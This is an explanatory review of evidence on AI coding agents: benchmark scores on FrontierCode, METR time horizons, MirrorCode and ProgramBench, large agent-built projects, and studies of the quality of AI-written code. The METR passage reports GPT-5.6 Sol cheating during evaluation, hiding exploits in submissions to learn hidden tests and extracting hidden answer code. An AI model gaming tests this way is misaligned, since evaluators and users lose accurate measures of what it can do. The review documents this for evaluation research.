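Claude Opus 4.8 consistently put only the first line through the function and wrote the others straight to standard error, which C++ calls `std::cerr`:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This file is very large.\n";
std::cerr << "Loading it may take a while.\n";
```

Both versions print the same text, so testing the output cannot distinguish them. But if an engineer changed `LOG_WARNING` a year later to write to a log file, the first version would send the whole warning to the file, while the second would send only the opening line and still print the rest on the screen. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so Opus 4.8 failed the task even though its program behaved correctly.

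The blocker is defensible, since the instructions ask for the new function in every warning. The purpose of the task was to let an engineer change every warning in one place, and the second version partly defeats it. But the repair would take a minute, and in a real review the maintainer would have left a comment and waited for a new version. Patches that score zero on FrontierCode therefore range from useless ones to ones that need a single correction.

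### Scores on three versions

Cognition grouped the 150 tasks of version 1.0 into three sets. Diamond is the hardest 50, Main is the hardest 100 and Extended is all 150. Cognition ran each model five times at each setting for how long the model reasons, and reported the average score at the best setting. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on all three sets, with 13.4% on Diamond, 34.3% on Main and 51.8% on Extended. On Diamond, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.7%.

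A solution passes only if it meets all of the maintainers' firm requirements. Failed solutions score zero and passing ones score at most 100%, so the average score cannot exceed the pass rate. Opus 4.8 averaged 51.8% on the full set, so it met every firm requirement on at least 51.8% of its attempts.

Version 1.1 followed within weeks, and in October Cognition released version 2.0 with new and larger tasks. The table gives the scores Cognition published for both versions. The 1.1 scores are for the Main subset.

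| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

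The best scores from June (13.4%) and October (45.5%) aren't directly comparable, because they come from different models, tasks and rules. Even the small revision from version 1.0 to 1.1 affected scores. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) lists Opus 4.8 at 46.5% on the Main subset of version 1.1, 12 points above its score on the Main subset of 1.0.

Version 2.0 is harder than 1.1 because its reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines, and its tasks have 43% more blockers. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero, so extra blockers lower scores quickly. For example, a model that satisfies each blocker 95% of the time, independently of the others, would clear seven blockers on about 70% of attempts and ten on about 60%.

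Many of the new criteria concern what Cognition calls thoroughness. For example, the instructions may describe a bug in one part of the code, and the agent has to notice that a parallel part has the same bug and fix both.

The rate at which models are improving is only clear from scores on the same version of the benchmark. On the Main subset of version 1.1, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 38.5%, Opus 4.8 scored 46.5% and Opus 5.5 scored 54.6%, a gain of about eight points each time. GPT-5.5 scored 43.0% on the same subset, and GPT-6 Astra scored 53.3%. Progress has been steady, but slower than on SWE-bench Pro. Cognition's October figures do not include the newer Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, so the best current score on version 2.0 may well be above 45.5%.

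### How far to trust FrontierCode

Cognition has an interest in these numbers because it sells a coding agent and uses FrontierCode to advertise the models it trains. Its *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) opens with the claim that the model came within a point of Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode 1.1 while costing 64% less. Seven weeks later, on version 2.0, SWE-2 fell from third to sixth of the eight models in the table.

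Cognition doesn't seem to have trained SWE-2 to do well on the older tasks in particular. It built SWE-2 from Kimi K3, and SWE-2 was 5.8 points ahead of Kimi K3 on version 1.1 and 6.2 points ahead on 2.0, so the extra training helped about as much on the new tasks as on the old. Most of SWE-2's fall seems to come from Kimi K3's weakness on larger tasks. Cognition also deserves credit for publishing the comparison.

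FrontierCode's tasks are private, so their rubrics are less likely to end up in training data, but outsiders can't check whether a blocker is reasonable or an AI grader consistent. Epoch AI did not run the models itself, and its *FrontierCode 1.1* repeats Cognition's scores. Lu and colleagues say that FrontierCode makes 81% fewer errors than rival benchmarks, but they apply this figure in one place to wrong solutions that the grading accepts, and in another to both these and correct solutions that it rejects. Although the tasks are private, an agent can find a fix online because the projects are public. Since version 1.1, Cognition has given a score of zero to runs that it flags for doing so.

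Cognition has published no score for human engineers, so 45.5% is hard to interpret. METR's maintainers sent back a third of the human patches that their projects had already merged, so a skilled engineer would be unlikely to score 100% on FrontierCode. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the code the project merged, partly because Cognition's checks kept finding subtle faults in that code. In one case an agent found a security hole, which Cognition reported to the maintainers. A rubric that catches such faults would also lower the scores of some engineers who wrote the merged code.

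The standard also comes from well-known open-source projects, which need strict rules to manage contributions from many strangers. METR makes this point about the two projects in its 2025 study, and adds that agents may do better where such rules are looser. A company's internal tool may need much less documentation than scikit-learn, but a bug fixed in only one of two places would still cause problems there.

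### What a second attempt could recover

Neither METR nor Cognition lets a model respond to a reviewer, so neither measures how many rejected patches a round of comments would make mergeable. METR's data allow a rough estimate, because its maintainers also rated each patch's progress towards being mergeable. If every patch rated above 80% counts as a success, the raw gap between test and maintainer pass rates shrinks from 34.9 points to 23.8. Nearly a third of the gap was therefore patches that were almost mergeable, and one round of comments might have been enough for most of them. Maintainers thought the other two thirds needed more substantial work.

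In the 2025 study, METR's researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average, and never less than 15, to make each of the four test-passing patches mergeable. The original engineers had taken 1.3 hours on average to complete a whole task, so the repair would take about a third as long. METR calls these estimates very rough. They also assume that a person does the repair. A current agent would fix many of the faults, such as missing documentation, in a few minutes, but a reviewer would still have to find them first.

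Records from live projects show how AI-written code gets accepted in practice, but they are weak evidence of its quality because acceptance can be a formality. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined several agents' attempts to speed up slow code. For three of them, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, the person running the agent merged 81%, 95% and 84% of the accepted changes, usually within minutes and without a recorded review. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that two thirds of human review conversations about AI-written code went beyond the first round, compared with 0.2% of those about human-written code. Part of that difference may arise only because agents tend to answer every comment.

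Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, found that agents' pull requests succeeded when rounds of comments and corrections brought the code closer to what the reviewers expected. This fits the idea that feedback makes a good share of rejected work acceptable. But reviewers choose which pull requests to spend time on, and they may have put more effort into those that already nearly met their expectations.

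## How large a programming job can AI finish without human help?

The patches METR's maintainers read were small, but a company that hopes to hand over whole projects needs to know how much an agent can do without help. METR measures this in hours of human work. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, tests it by having agents rebuild entire programs.

### Tasks measured in human hours

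METR pays skilled professionals, who have about five years of experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. It defines the task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. An AI agent tries the same task six times. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

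The curve is logistic, which means it has this form:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b × log(h / t)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, p is the agent's chance of success, h is the 50% horizon, and b is how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. For a task exactly as long as the horizon, h/t is 1, so both sides are zero and p is 50%. Suppose the horizon is four hours and b is 1. The odds of success are then h/t. A one-hour task has odds of 4 to 1, or 80%, so the agent's 80% horizon is one hour. A 16-hour task has odds of 1 to 4, or 20%.

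A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about four hours. Agents usually finish several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average across such tasks, and the chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

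The human times also come from people who are new to the code. METR compares these people to new hires or freelancers, and says a professional who knew the project would probably be faster. So an eight-hour horizon covers less than a day of an experienced engineer's usual work.

### From five hours to a working week

At the start of 2026, the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. In January, Cotra predicted that the record would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). METR then estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Cotra, who had by then joined METR, already thought her forecast was much too conservative.

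METR published new measurements on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks they can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. Cotra had put the chance of AI passing that level, about 40 hours, at only one in five.

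METR has serious doubts about horizons this long. In January, it enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). It had measured human times for only five of those and estimated the rest. With so few long tasks, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The November update added much longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still conclude in METR's report on the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

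Cheating also makes the numbers less certain. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn what the hidden tests contained. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The horizon estimate depended heavily on how METR detected and treated these attempts. OpenAI had to approve the text before METR could publish it, so the report is unlikely to exaggerate the problem.

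Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans affect the growth rate of AI time horizons less than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for such errors, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR averages only the successful human attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Including the failures raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

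But the choice of tasks does affect the rate. With the larger set, METR found a doubling time of 131 days since 2023, against 165 days with the old one, because estimates for some older models fell and those for newer ones rose. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that among the same 228 tasks, those that take people 30 minutes are hardly harder for AI than those that take two minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. A tenfold gain in a model's horizon is therefore much easier from 3 to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to five hours. If horizons have kept doubling at the same pace beyond 30 minutes, the models' underlying ability has probably been rising faster than before.

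### Rebuilding programs without their source code

MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR and released in June 2026, tests AI on much larger jobs. The agent has to rebuild an existing program that people control by typing commands. It gets the program's documentation and some example tests, and it can run the original any number of times, but it can't see the source code or use the internet. The 25 programs range from a calendar utility to tools for cryptography and data compression.

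Epoch AI runs hundreds or thousands of tests on each solution and counts it as solved only if its output matches the original program's character for character on every test. The agent can score its work against some of the tests while it is building, but on average 34% stay hidden, so a program that only stored the answers to the visible tests would fail. Epoch AI also grades each solution on a separate machine without the original program, so an agent can't submit a wrapper that runs the original. When the researchers told an agent to cheat, it found no way to do so.

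Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes the best-known case, in which Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt Gotree, a toolkit for working with evolutionary trees, in 14 hours for $251. Gotree has about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks (80 to 680 working hours). That range is wide, and nobody has timed a person on the task, but the agent took less than a fifth of even the lowest estimate.

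The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, failing only an unusual case in a rarely used command that changes date annotations. Under MirrorCode's rule the task counts as unsolved, though users of the program would hardly notice the failure.

The difference between perfect and nearly perfect also explains some conflicting reports. In *Import AI 466*, Clark quotes the researchers as saying that 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run, another four had a run above 99%, and large programs such as Apple's configuration language pkl (61,000 lines) were successfully rebuilt. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reported that no model solved any of the large tasks. Both are probably right, because the researchers also describe gotree as successfully rebuilt, although none of its runs was perfect.

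Claude Opus 4.7 led at launch with a solve rate of 56%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 32%. The researchers estimated that the best models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs. Newer models have since succeeded all three, so the best agents can probably now score well above 56%. The agents struggled most with ruff, which checks and formats Python code, and had particular trouble with a mathematics package and a library that authenticates email. Even failed attempts typically passed at least 90% of the tests.

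Epoch AI spends far more on each attempt than is usual for a benchmark. One run on a large program lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. Epoch AI's leaderboard now limits each attempt to seven days and 10 billion tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write). The leaderboard covers only the 15 medium and large programs, each in two programming languages, so its scores can't be compared with results for all 25.

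Because the programs are open source, the models have probably seen the original code in training. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that agents rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on some that they did show signs of having memorised. This is decent evidence that memorisation isn't the main explanation for the agents' success, though Epoch AI doesn't rule out that it helped. The leaderboard's second language is usually Ada, which has little public code to learn from, and an agent that remembered gotree's Go code would still have to translate it.

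### Why ProgramBench gave such a different result

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), published a month before MirrorCode by researchers at Meta and two universities, set nearly the same task. It gave nine models 200 programs to rebuild, from small command-line tools to FFmpeg, which handles most video formats. No model passed all the tests for any program. Claude Opus 4.7 again did best, passing at least 95% of the tests on six programs (3%).

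| | MirrorCode | ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 25 | 200 |
| What the agent gets | The program to run, documentation, example tests | The program to run, documentation |
| Tests it can check its work against | About two thirds | None |
| Limits on an attempt | 1 billion tokens for most programs, no time limit | 6 hours and 1,000 steps |
| Claude Opus 4.7's cost | $251 for gotree | $3.81 per program on average |
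| Programs Claude Opus 4.7 fully rebuilt | 56% | 0% |

Size can't be the whole explanation, because half of ProgramBench's programs have fewer than 8,635 lines, which makes them smaller than gotree. The time limit rarely cut the work short, since the agent chose to submit its program in 98.1% of the 1,800 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.7 despite costing seven times as much per program.

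The specification was as complete in ProgramBench as in MirrorCode, since an agent could find out any behaviour by running the original program, and Yang and colleagues checked that the tests used no option missing from the documentation. But an agent has to think of a case before it can try it. Agents in MirrorCode could see from a list of failing tests what was still wrong, and the lack of such feedback in ProgramBench probably explains why Opus 4.7 stopped after an average of 93 model calls. No one has tested this directly by running ProgramBench with visible tests, and the two benchmarks also used different harnesses.

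When ProgramBench left the structure of the code up to agents, they wrote shorter programs with fewer files than the originals. Among solutions that passed at least 75% of the tests, the typical one had 1,173 lines in three files, while the original had 3,068 lines in 15. The agents also wrote far fewer but longer functions. Some of the missing lines must be missing features, and a short program is not bad in itself, but an engineer who had to change one of these programs later would find most of its code in a few files.

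### A C compiler and a web browser

Yang and colleagues used one agent per program and suggest that teams of agents might do better. Early in 2026, two companies publicly tried this on programs much larger than gotree.

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes having 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler in the programming language Rust, without internet access. After two weeks and nearly $20,000, they had about 100,000 lines of code that could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three types of processor. The compiler passed about 99% of the tests in most of the standard compiler test suites he tried.

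Carlini left the compiler's code to the agents and put most of his effort into the tests and the feedback they received. At one point all 16 agents were stuck on the same bug when compiling the kernel, each fixing it and overwriting the others' work. To fix this, he had GCC, the established free compiler, build most of the kernel's files and left a random few to the new compiler, so that the agents hit different bugs. This took engineering skill, and it relied on an existing compiler that could already build the kernel.

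He acknowledged the new compiler's limits. It still relied on GCC for a piece of the code that starts Linux on ordinary PCs. Even with all its optimisations on, the programs it produced were less efficient than GCC's with optimisations off. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones. Outsiders soon found more problems. The first one reported on the compiler's public page was that it failed to compile "hello world", a very simple program, because on some machines it could not find the standard files that C programs include. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler toolkit LLVM, reviewed the code and judged it a competent textbook compiler, with some parts designed more to pass the tests than to handle C in general.

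Cursor's browser was less successful. Wilson Lin reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026) that a large team of agents had worked for close to a week and written more than a million lines of code. Some agents planned, others did the work, and another judged whether to continue. Cursor gave no price for the browser, though it said its experiments had used trillions of tokens. Developers who downloaded the code found that it did not compile and that the project's own automatic checks had been failing. The browser also relied on code from Servo, an existing browser engine, to read web pages, although Cursor had presented it as built from scratch. After Cursor repaired the build, the browser could display simple pages legibly, but with obvious faults.

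The compiler was a real achievement, while the browser mainly showed that agents can produce a great deal of code. Carlini's agents could check their compiler against extensive tests and another compiler that already worked. Cursor advertised that its browser had a million lines of code, but outsiders couldn't tell from that whether it worked.

### Beating published research code

*FrontierCS 2* tests whether an agent can improve on existing code, which is a different skill from copying a program's behaviour. Mang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) took 48 tasks, nearly all from published computer-science research, and deleted the code that contained each paper's contribution. The agent had five hours to write a replacement. It could submit versions for scoring along the way, but it passed only if its final version beat the original on every measure, including on test cases it had never seen.

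Claude Opus 5.5 passed 58% of the tasks, and none of the other 11 agents passed half. There were 16 tasks that no agent passed. Each agent had only one attempt per task, so a difference of a few points between two agents is weak evidence that one is better.

One task involved a method for looking up a database entry without revealing to the server which entry it is. The original code sent extra values with every reply, though the user needed only one of them. Muse Wonder 1.0 replaced them with two checksums, a technique disk arrays use to recover from failed drives, and made each lookup much smaller than any other passing agent did. GPT-6.1 Sol scored slightly higher despite reducing the size far less. Mang and colleagues noticed Muse Wonder's better idea only when they read the code.

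### Work with no program to copy

Some ordinary jobs look like MirrorCode. A bank that replaces an old payments system with one in a newer language can run both and compare the results, so the agents' success with gotree is directly relevant. Fixing the accounting program's export button is different, because a perfect copy of the existing program would still cut off files at 1,000 rows, which is what customers are complaining about.

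In some work, somebody first has to decide what the right output is. METR included some work of this kind in its November update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI, and that METR's researchers scored the tests and found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Neither task is a software job, but both require judgement about what is worth doing. The models are probably weak at such tasks partly because AI companies train them by rewarding solutions that a computer can check, and such checks are much easier to write for code and mathematics.

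Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them, including the two that lead its index of general capability, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. That standard is demanding, and a model that falls short of it can still save an employee hours.

The size of the difference is harder to establish. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons based on benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If a benchmark implied that a model could do 33-hour tasks, OpenAI's staff could rely on it for tasks of about one hour. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew more slowly between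 June and October than METR's trend would predict. He estimated the benchmark horizons from Epoch AI's index instead of using METR's measurements, so an error in the conversion would change the ratios. The companies' tasks also come from people who know the projects well, while METR times newcomers, so the same work would count as a shorter task at OpenAI than at METR. That probably explains part of the difference, but newcomers would have to be about thirty times slower to explain all of it.

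## How does AI-written code in real projects compare with human-written code?

Developers have merged a great deal of AI-written code into real projects, so researchers can compare it with the human-written code around it instead of relying only on benchmarks and demonstrations. The main difficulty is identifying the AI-written code, because finished code looks much the same whoever wrote it.

### Telling AI code from human code

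Some researchers find AI-written code by searching for comments such as "generated by ChatGPT", but this finds only code that developers labeled. Others use a project's history, since a commit can name an AI tool as co-author and many agents open pull requests that can be traced to them. AIDev, a widely used collection of such pull requests, has 932,791 from 116,211 repositories, according to *VeeReview* (2026). It misses code that developers copied from a chatbot and submitted as their own, and it attributes the whole pull request to the agent even if a person rewrote half of it. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) left out OpenAI's Codex because its label doesn't show what Codex contributed.

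A classifier can guess from the style of code whether AI wrote it, but Tran, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production*, note that these detectors work poorly on models and settings they were not built for. The team works at Google and had data that outside researchers don't have. Google's tools record where code comes from as engineers write it, so the team knew which characters a person had typed and which had come from AI.

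Some studies don't label code as AI-written or human-written. *Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?* (2026) compares the same mature Java and Python projects in 2021, 2024 and 2026, and treats the later years as having more AI use.

Labelling errors usually make AI-written and human-written code look more alike than they are. Suppose 30% of AI-written functions have some fault and 20% of human-written ones do. If 13% of the functions a study labels "AI" are really human, and 20% of those it labels "human" are really AI, the measured fault rates will be 28.7% for the "AI" group and 22% for the "human" group. The real difference of 10 points shrinks to 6.7. Using human code from before AI tools existed keeps AI code out of the human group, but it doesn't keep human code out of the AI group, and it makes the human code older.

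### Code labelled "generated by ChatGPT"

The largest study to identify AI-written code by its comments is *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). They searched GitHub for 66 phrases, such as "by ChatGPT" and "using Claude", in code from before the end of 2025. After removing files that mentioned an AI tool for some other reason, they had 19,816 files. A comment often covers only one function, so they worked out which part of the file each one referred to, which gave them 42,792 functions and similar pieces of code and 9,843 whole files. They checked 100 of each by hand and found that 87 of the functions and 98 of the files were AI-written.

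For each piece of AI code, they looked for up to two human-written pieces of similar length, in the same project and language and as near as possible to the same folder. The human code had to predate the project's first known AI commit and come from a period when the project was no longer growing or shrinking quickly. These sensible controls deal with the most obvious objection, that AI code may be more common in certain kinds of project.

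Mao and colleagues compared AI-written and human-written code on more than 50 measures and found mostly small differences. One measure, cyclomatic complexity, is one plus the number of places where a function chooses between paths, such as an `if` or a loop. In the first version of the study, from March 2026, it averaged 2.62 for AI functions and 2.47 for human ones, a difference of about 3% of a standard deviation. Correcting for a 13% labelling error would only raise the difference from 0.15 to about 0.17. AI functions were longer, averaging 8.2 statements against 5.6, and they put loops and conditions inside one another slightly more often. But the few very large, complex functions were mostly human-written.

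AI code also had less duplication. In the March version, 18.7% of its lines duplicated other code, compared with 25.9% of human lines. In a later revision, the figures were 14.3% and 27.6%. Nearly all of the difference came from code that people had repeated across files. Mao and colleagues interpret this as people reusing shared templates while AI writes new code each time. That may be right, but AI could then also be rewriting functions that already exist, such as a date formatter, and the new version wouldn't count as a duplicate if its code was worded differently.

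The results varied a good deal by programming language. Mao and colleagues ran CodeQL, a tool that scans code for known kinds of mistake, and counted its alerts. These are the March figures:

| Language | Alerts per 1,000 lines, AI | Alerts per 1,000 lines, human |
|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 13.98 | 6.25 |
| C++ | 5.64 | 3.88 |
| C | 4.95 | 4.28 |
| C# | 13.25 | 12.20 |
| Java | 15.12 | 16.32 |
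| Python | 18.63 | 21.71 |
| TypeScript | 4.92 | 5.68 |
| Ruby | 0.24 | 1.29 |

AI-written code had 12.8 alerts per 1,000 lines overall, compared with 11.6 for human-written code. It did clearly worse in JavaScript, a little worse in the C family, and slightly better in Java, Python and TypeScript. About two thirds of the alerts in both groups were recommendations, and the most common alert was for a value that the code stores but never uses, so the alert rate mainly measures tidiness. AI-written code had about twice as many high-risk security alerts but fewer critical ones.

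Mao and colleagues also found that developers changed 2.0% of the AI files and 0.3% of the human files within 90 days. But the AI files came from commits that changed 93 files on average, and the human files from commits that changed 345. Commits that large are often bulk uploads, such as a whole library copied in at once, and people seldom edit such files soon afterwards. The rule about stable periods should exclude many of these uploads, but the finding is still weak evidence that AI code needs more repair.

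The study relies on developers leaving labels such as "generated by ChatGPT" in their files. Most of the labels named ChatGPT, and for much of this period using ChatGPT meant pasting code from a chat window. Developers who work with agents all day probably don't label every function, so the study mostly describes an earlier way of using AI.

### What Google found in its own C++

Tran and colleagues followed 3.52 million changes that Google's engineers submitted between April 2025 and April 2026. By the end, AI had written nearly 70% of the code whose origin was known. Their detailed comparison covers 10.46 million lines of C++, a language programmers use when speed matters.

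AI-written C++ had more problems than human-written C++ with how parts of the program connect to one another. It also tended to write out loops where Google's own libraries have a faster ready-made function, and it copied data unnecessarily more often. For example, a loop that begins `for (auto row : rows)` copies every row before reading it, while `for (const auto& row : rows)` reads each row where it is. Both give the same answer, so tests pass either way, but exporting a million rows with the first loop would make a million unnecessary copies.

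Such faults cost Google money. Reviewers spent more effort on AI-written changes, and the code used 5–8% more computing resources. Tran and colleagues estimated the extra computing use by comparing functions written mostly by AI with functions typed by people. They matched the functions by how heavily engineers had edited them and adjusted for the growth of each application. The adjustment can't account for every difference in use. If engineers used AI more for new features, and those features became popular, the AI-written functions would use more computing time without being less efficient. Still, Google sells AI coding tools and has no reason to exaggerate their faults.

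The team then tested a possible fix by deleting the bodies of 50 functions and having an agent rewrite them, with and without feedback about the faults common in AI code. The feedback cut the targeted warnings by 11.1%.

Google's result seems to contradict that of Mao and colleagues, who found that AI-written C++ classes (bundles of data and functions) depended on about a quarter as many other classes as human-written ones did. The most likely explanation is that the two teams studied different kinds of code. ChatGPT usually writes a self-contained class when asked for one. At Google, AI has to fit its code into one of the largest codebases in the world, and the problems arise in the connections to that existing code.

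### Faults that developers blame on AI

Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Issues*, collected cases in which developers said that AI had got something wrong. They searched public GitHub commits from January 2022 to October 2025 for messages like "fixed bug introduced by Copilot" and found 914 candidates. Two people read each one and confirmed 230. Many of the others had messages like "fix issues reported by Copilot", where the AI had found the fault. The team also read 299 conversations shared by developers in which ChatGPT apologised, and interviewed 20 people who code with AI.

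The resulting list has 87 kinds of issue, 50 of which earlier lists did not include. In about 39% of the cases the code did the wrong thing, in a quarter it would not build or broke the rules of the language, and in 12% it worked but was hard to read or maintain. The rest concerned tests, performance, documentation, configuration and the appearance of the program.

Some of the mistakes would be unusual for a person. When Copilot updated a script to use a new version of OpenSSL, an encryption library, it made up the checksum, a long number used to confirm that the download is genuine. The script would have downloaded the right version and then rejected it. In another project, Copilot sorted the options in a poll alphabetically without being asked. ChatGPT called a function that did not exist, apologised, suggested several other things that did not work, and eventually repeated the original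 error.

Other faults occur when AI fails to account for code already in the project. One developer had ChatGPT add a method that filled in sensible default values. It did this correctly, but deleted the method when he asked it to support more types of data. Another developer found that AI had rebuilt a component the project already had. Half the people interviewed complained about duplicated code.

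The list is a good guide to what a reviewer should look for, but it can't show how common any of these faults are. The search found 230 fixes in almost four years of public GitHub activity, and nobody knows how many AI-written changes in that time needed no fix. There is also no comparison group of fixes to human-written code. A developer who writes "fixed bug caused by Copilot" would probably not write the same about a colleague, and she has no reason to say who caused a bug when she fixes her own. Many developers also fix AI's mistakes without mentioning AI.

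Even the proportions of each type of error depend on where the researchers looked. Tufano and colleagues found 54 cases of a fundamentally wrong approach in the conversations and only seven in the commits, presumably because developers notice such errors before committing the code. Build errors came up 130 times in the conversations and 13 times in the interviews. They made up a quarter of all cases, but their share would have been much smaller with more interviews and fewer conversations.

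All 20 interviewees said AI saved them a lot of manual coding, but 16 had at some point completely given up on something it had written. Eight thought many of the faults in AI-written code resembled human ones, though nearly all the interviewees had also seen faults that seemed specific to AI.

### GitClear's figures on duplication and refactoring

The most quoted evidence that AI is making code worse comes from GitClear, a company that sells software for measuring developers' work. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) describes GitClear's analysis of 623 million code changes made between 2023 and 2026. Duplicated code, which GitClear defines as a repeated block of at least five meaningful lines, rose by 81% from its level before AI. Moved code, which a developer takes from one place and puts in another, often so that several parts of a program can share it,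 fell by 70%. GitClear treats moved code as a sign of refactoring, or improving the structure of code without changing what it does. Changes to code more than a year old fell by 74%.

GitClear also found 47% more code that masks errors. For example, if the accounting program can't read one customer's invoice, such code skips the invoice and produces a file that looks complete, instead of stopping the export or reporting the problem. William Harding, GitClear's chief executive, attributes this to AI's strong tendency to write code that nobody will label as defective.

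These large changes fit what developers told Tufano and colleagues, but they are trends over time, and other things besides AI changed between 2023 and 2026. GitClear counts a quarter of commits as AI-assisted. If those commits had moved no code and the rest had moved it at the old rate, moved code would have fallen by 25%, assuming commits of equal size. AI-assisted commits would have to be about seven times as large as the others to cause the whole 70% fall by themselves. So either a lot of AI code is in commits that GitClear counts as human, which is quite possible, or people are also refactoring less for other reasons.

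The firm has a commercial interest in the subject, since companies worried about their code are likely customers. The same is true of the Software Improvement Group, which assesses software for clients and whose *State of Software 2026* (2026) also reports more maintainability problems in AI-written code. Harding is nevertheless open about confounding. *AI Coding Tools Attract Top Performers* (Harding, 2026) used 2,172 weeks of data from commercial teams to compare developers by how much AI they used in a given week. Regular users produced 4.2 times as much as non-users and had 9.4 times as much code churn, which is new code that developers change or delete soon after writing it.

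Harding found that regular users' output had risen only about 25% from a year earlier, so most of the fourfold difference in output reflects who uses AI. Heavy users were more often senior engineers or people at startups, and developers use AI more in weeks when they are already getting a lot done. Differences between the people must also explain part of the ninefold difference in churn, but that difference is more than twice as large as the one in output, so churn isn't just a by-product of writing more code. Churn is also an ambiguous measure, since an engineer who tries three designs in a day and keeps the best one will produce a lot of it. Copied and pasted code was 4.1 times as high among regular users, about in line with their output.

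A better way to isolate the effect of AI is to compare projects that adopt a tool with similar projects that do not, over the same months. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) did this for Cursor. After adoption, projects added 28.6% more lines on average, though the gain was significant only in the first two months. Warnings from automatic code checkers rose by 30.3% and code complexity by 41.6%. More code would bring more warnings in any case, but both increases persisted after the initial burst of extra code. The share of duplicated lines did not change significantly.

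There is fairly good evidence that AI tools, at least those of 2024 and 2025, make projects more complex. The evidence that they fill projects with copied code is much weaker than one would think from the 81% figure. None of the studies that compared AI use with something other than an earlier period found more duplication for the amount of code written, and Mao and colleagues found less.

### Agents' pull requests

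Maintainers' decisions on agents' pull requests also provide evidence. Most studies of these decisions use the AIDev collection, but they report very different rejection rates. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* found that projects rejected 46% of 3,225 bug fixes by four agents. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) covered all kinds of change in popular projects and found that 39% of 11,048 pull requests failed. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) found a 32% rejection rate for GitHub Copilot, counting only pull requests that someone other than the creator had commented on.

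These differences come largely from what each study counted. Bug fixes may be harder to get right than changes to documentation, and the bug-fix study left out Codex, which accounts for a large part of AIDev. Ranking agents by their merge rates also requires knowing what people asked each of them to do.

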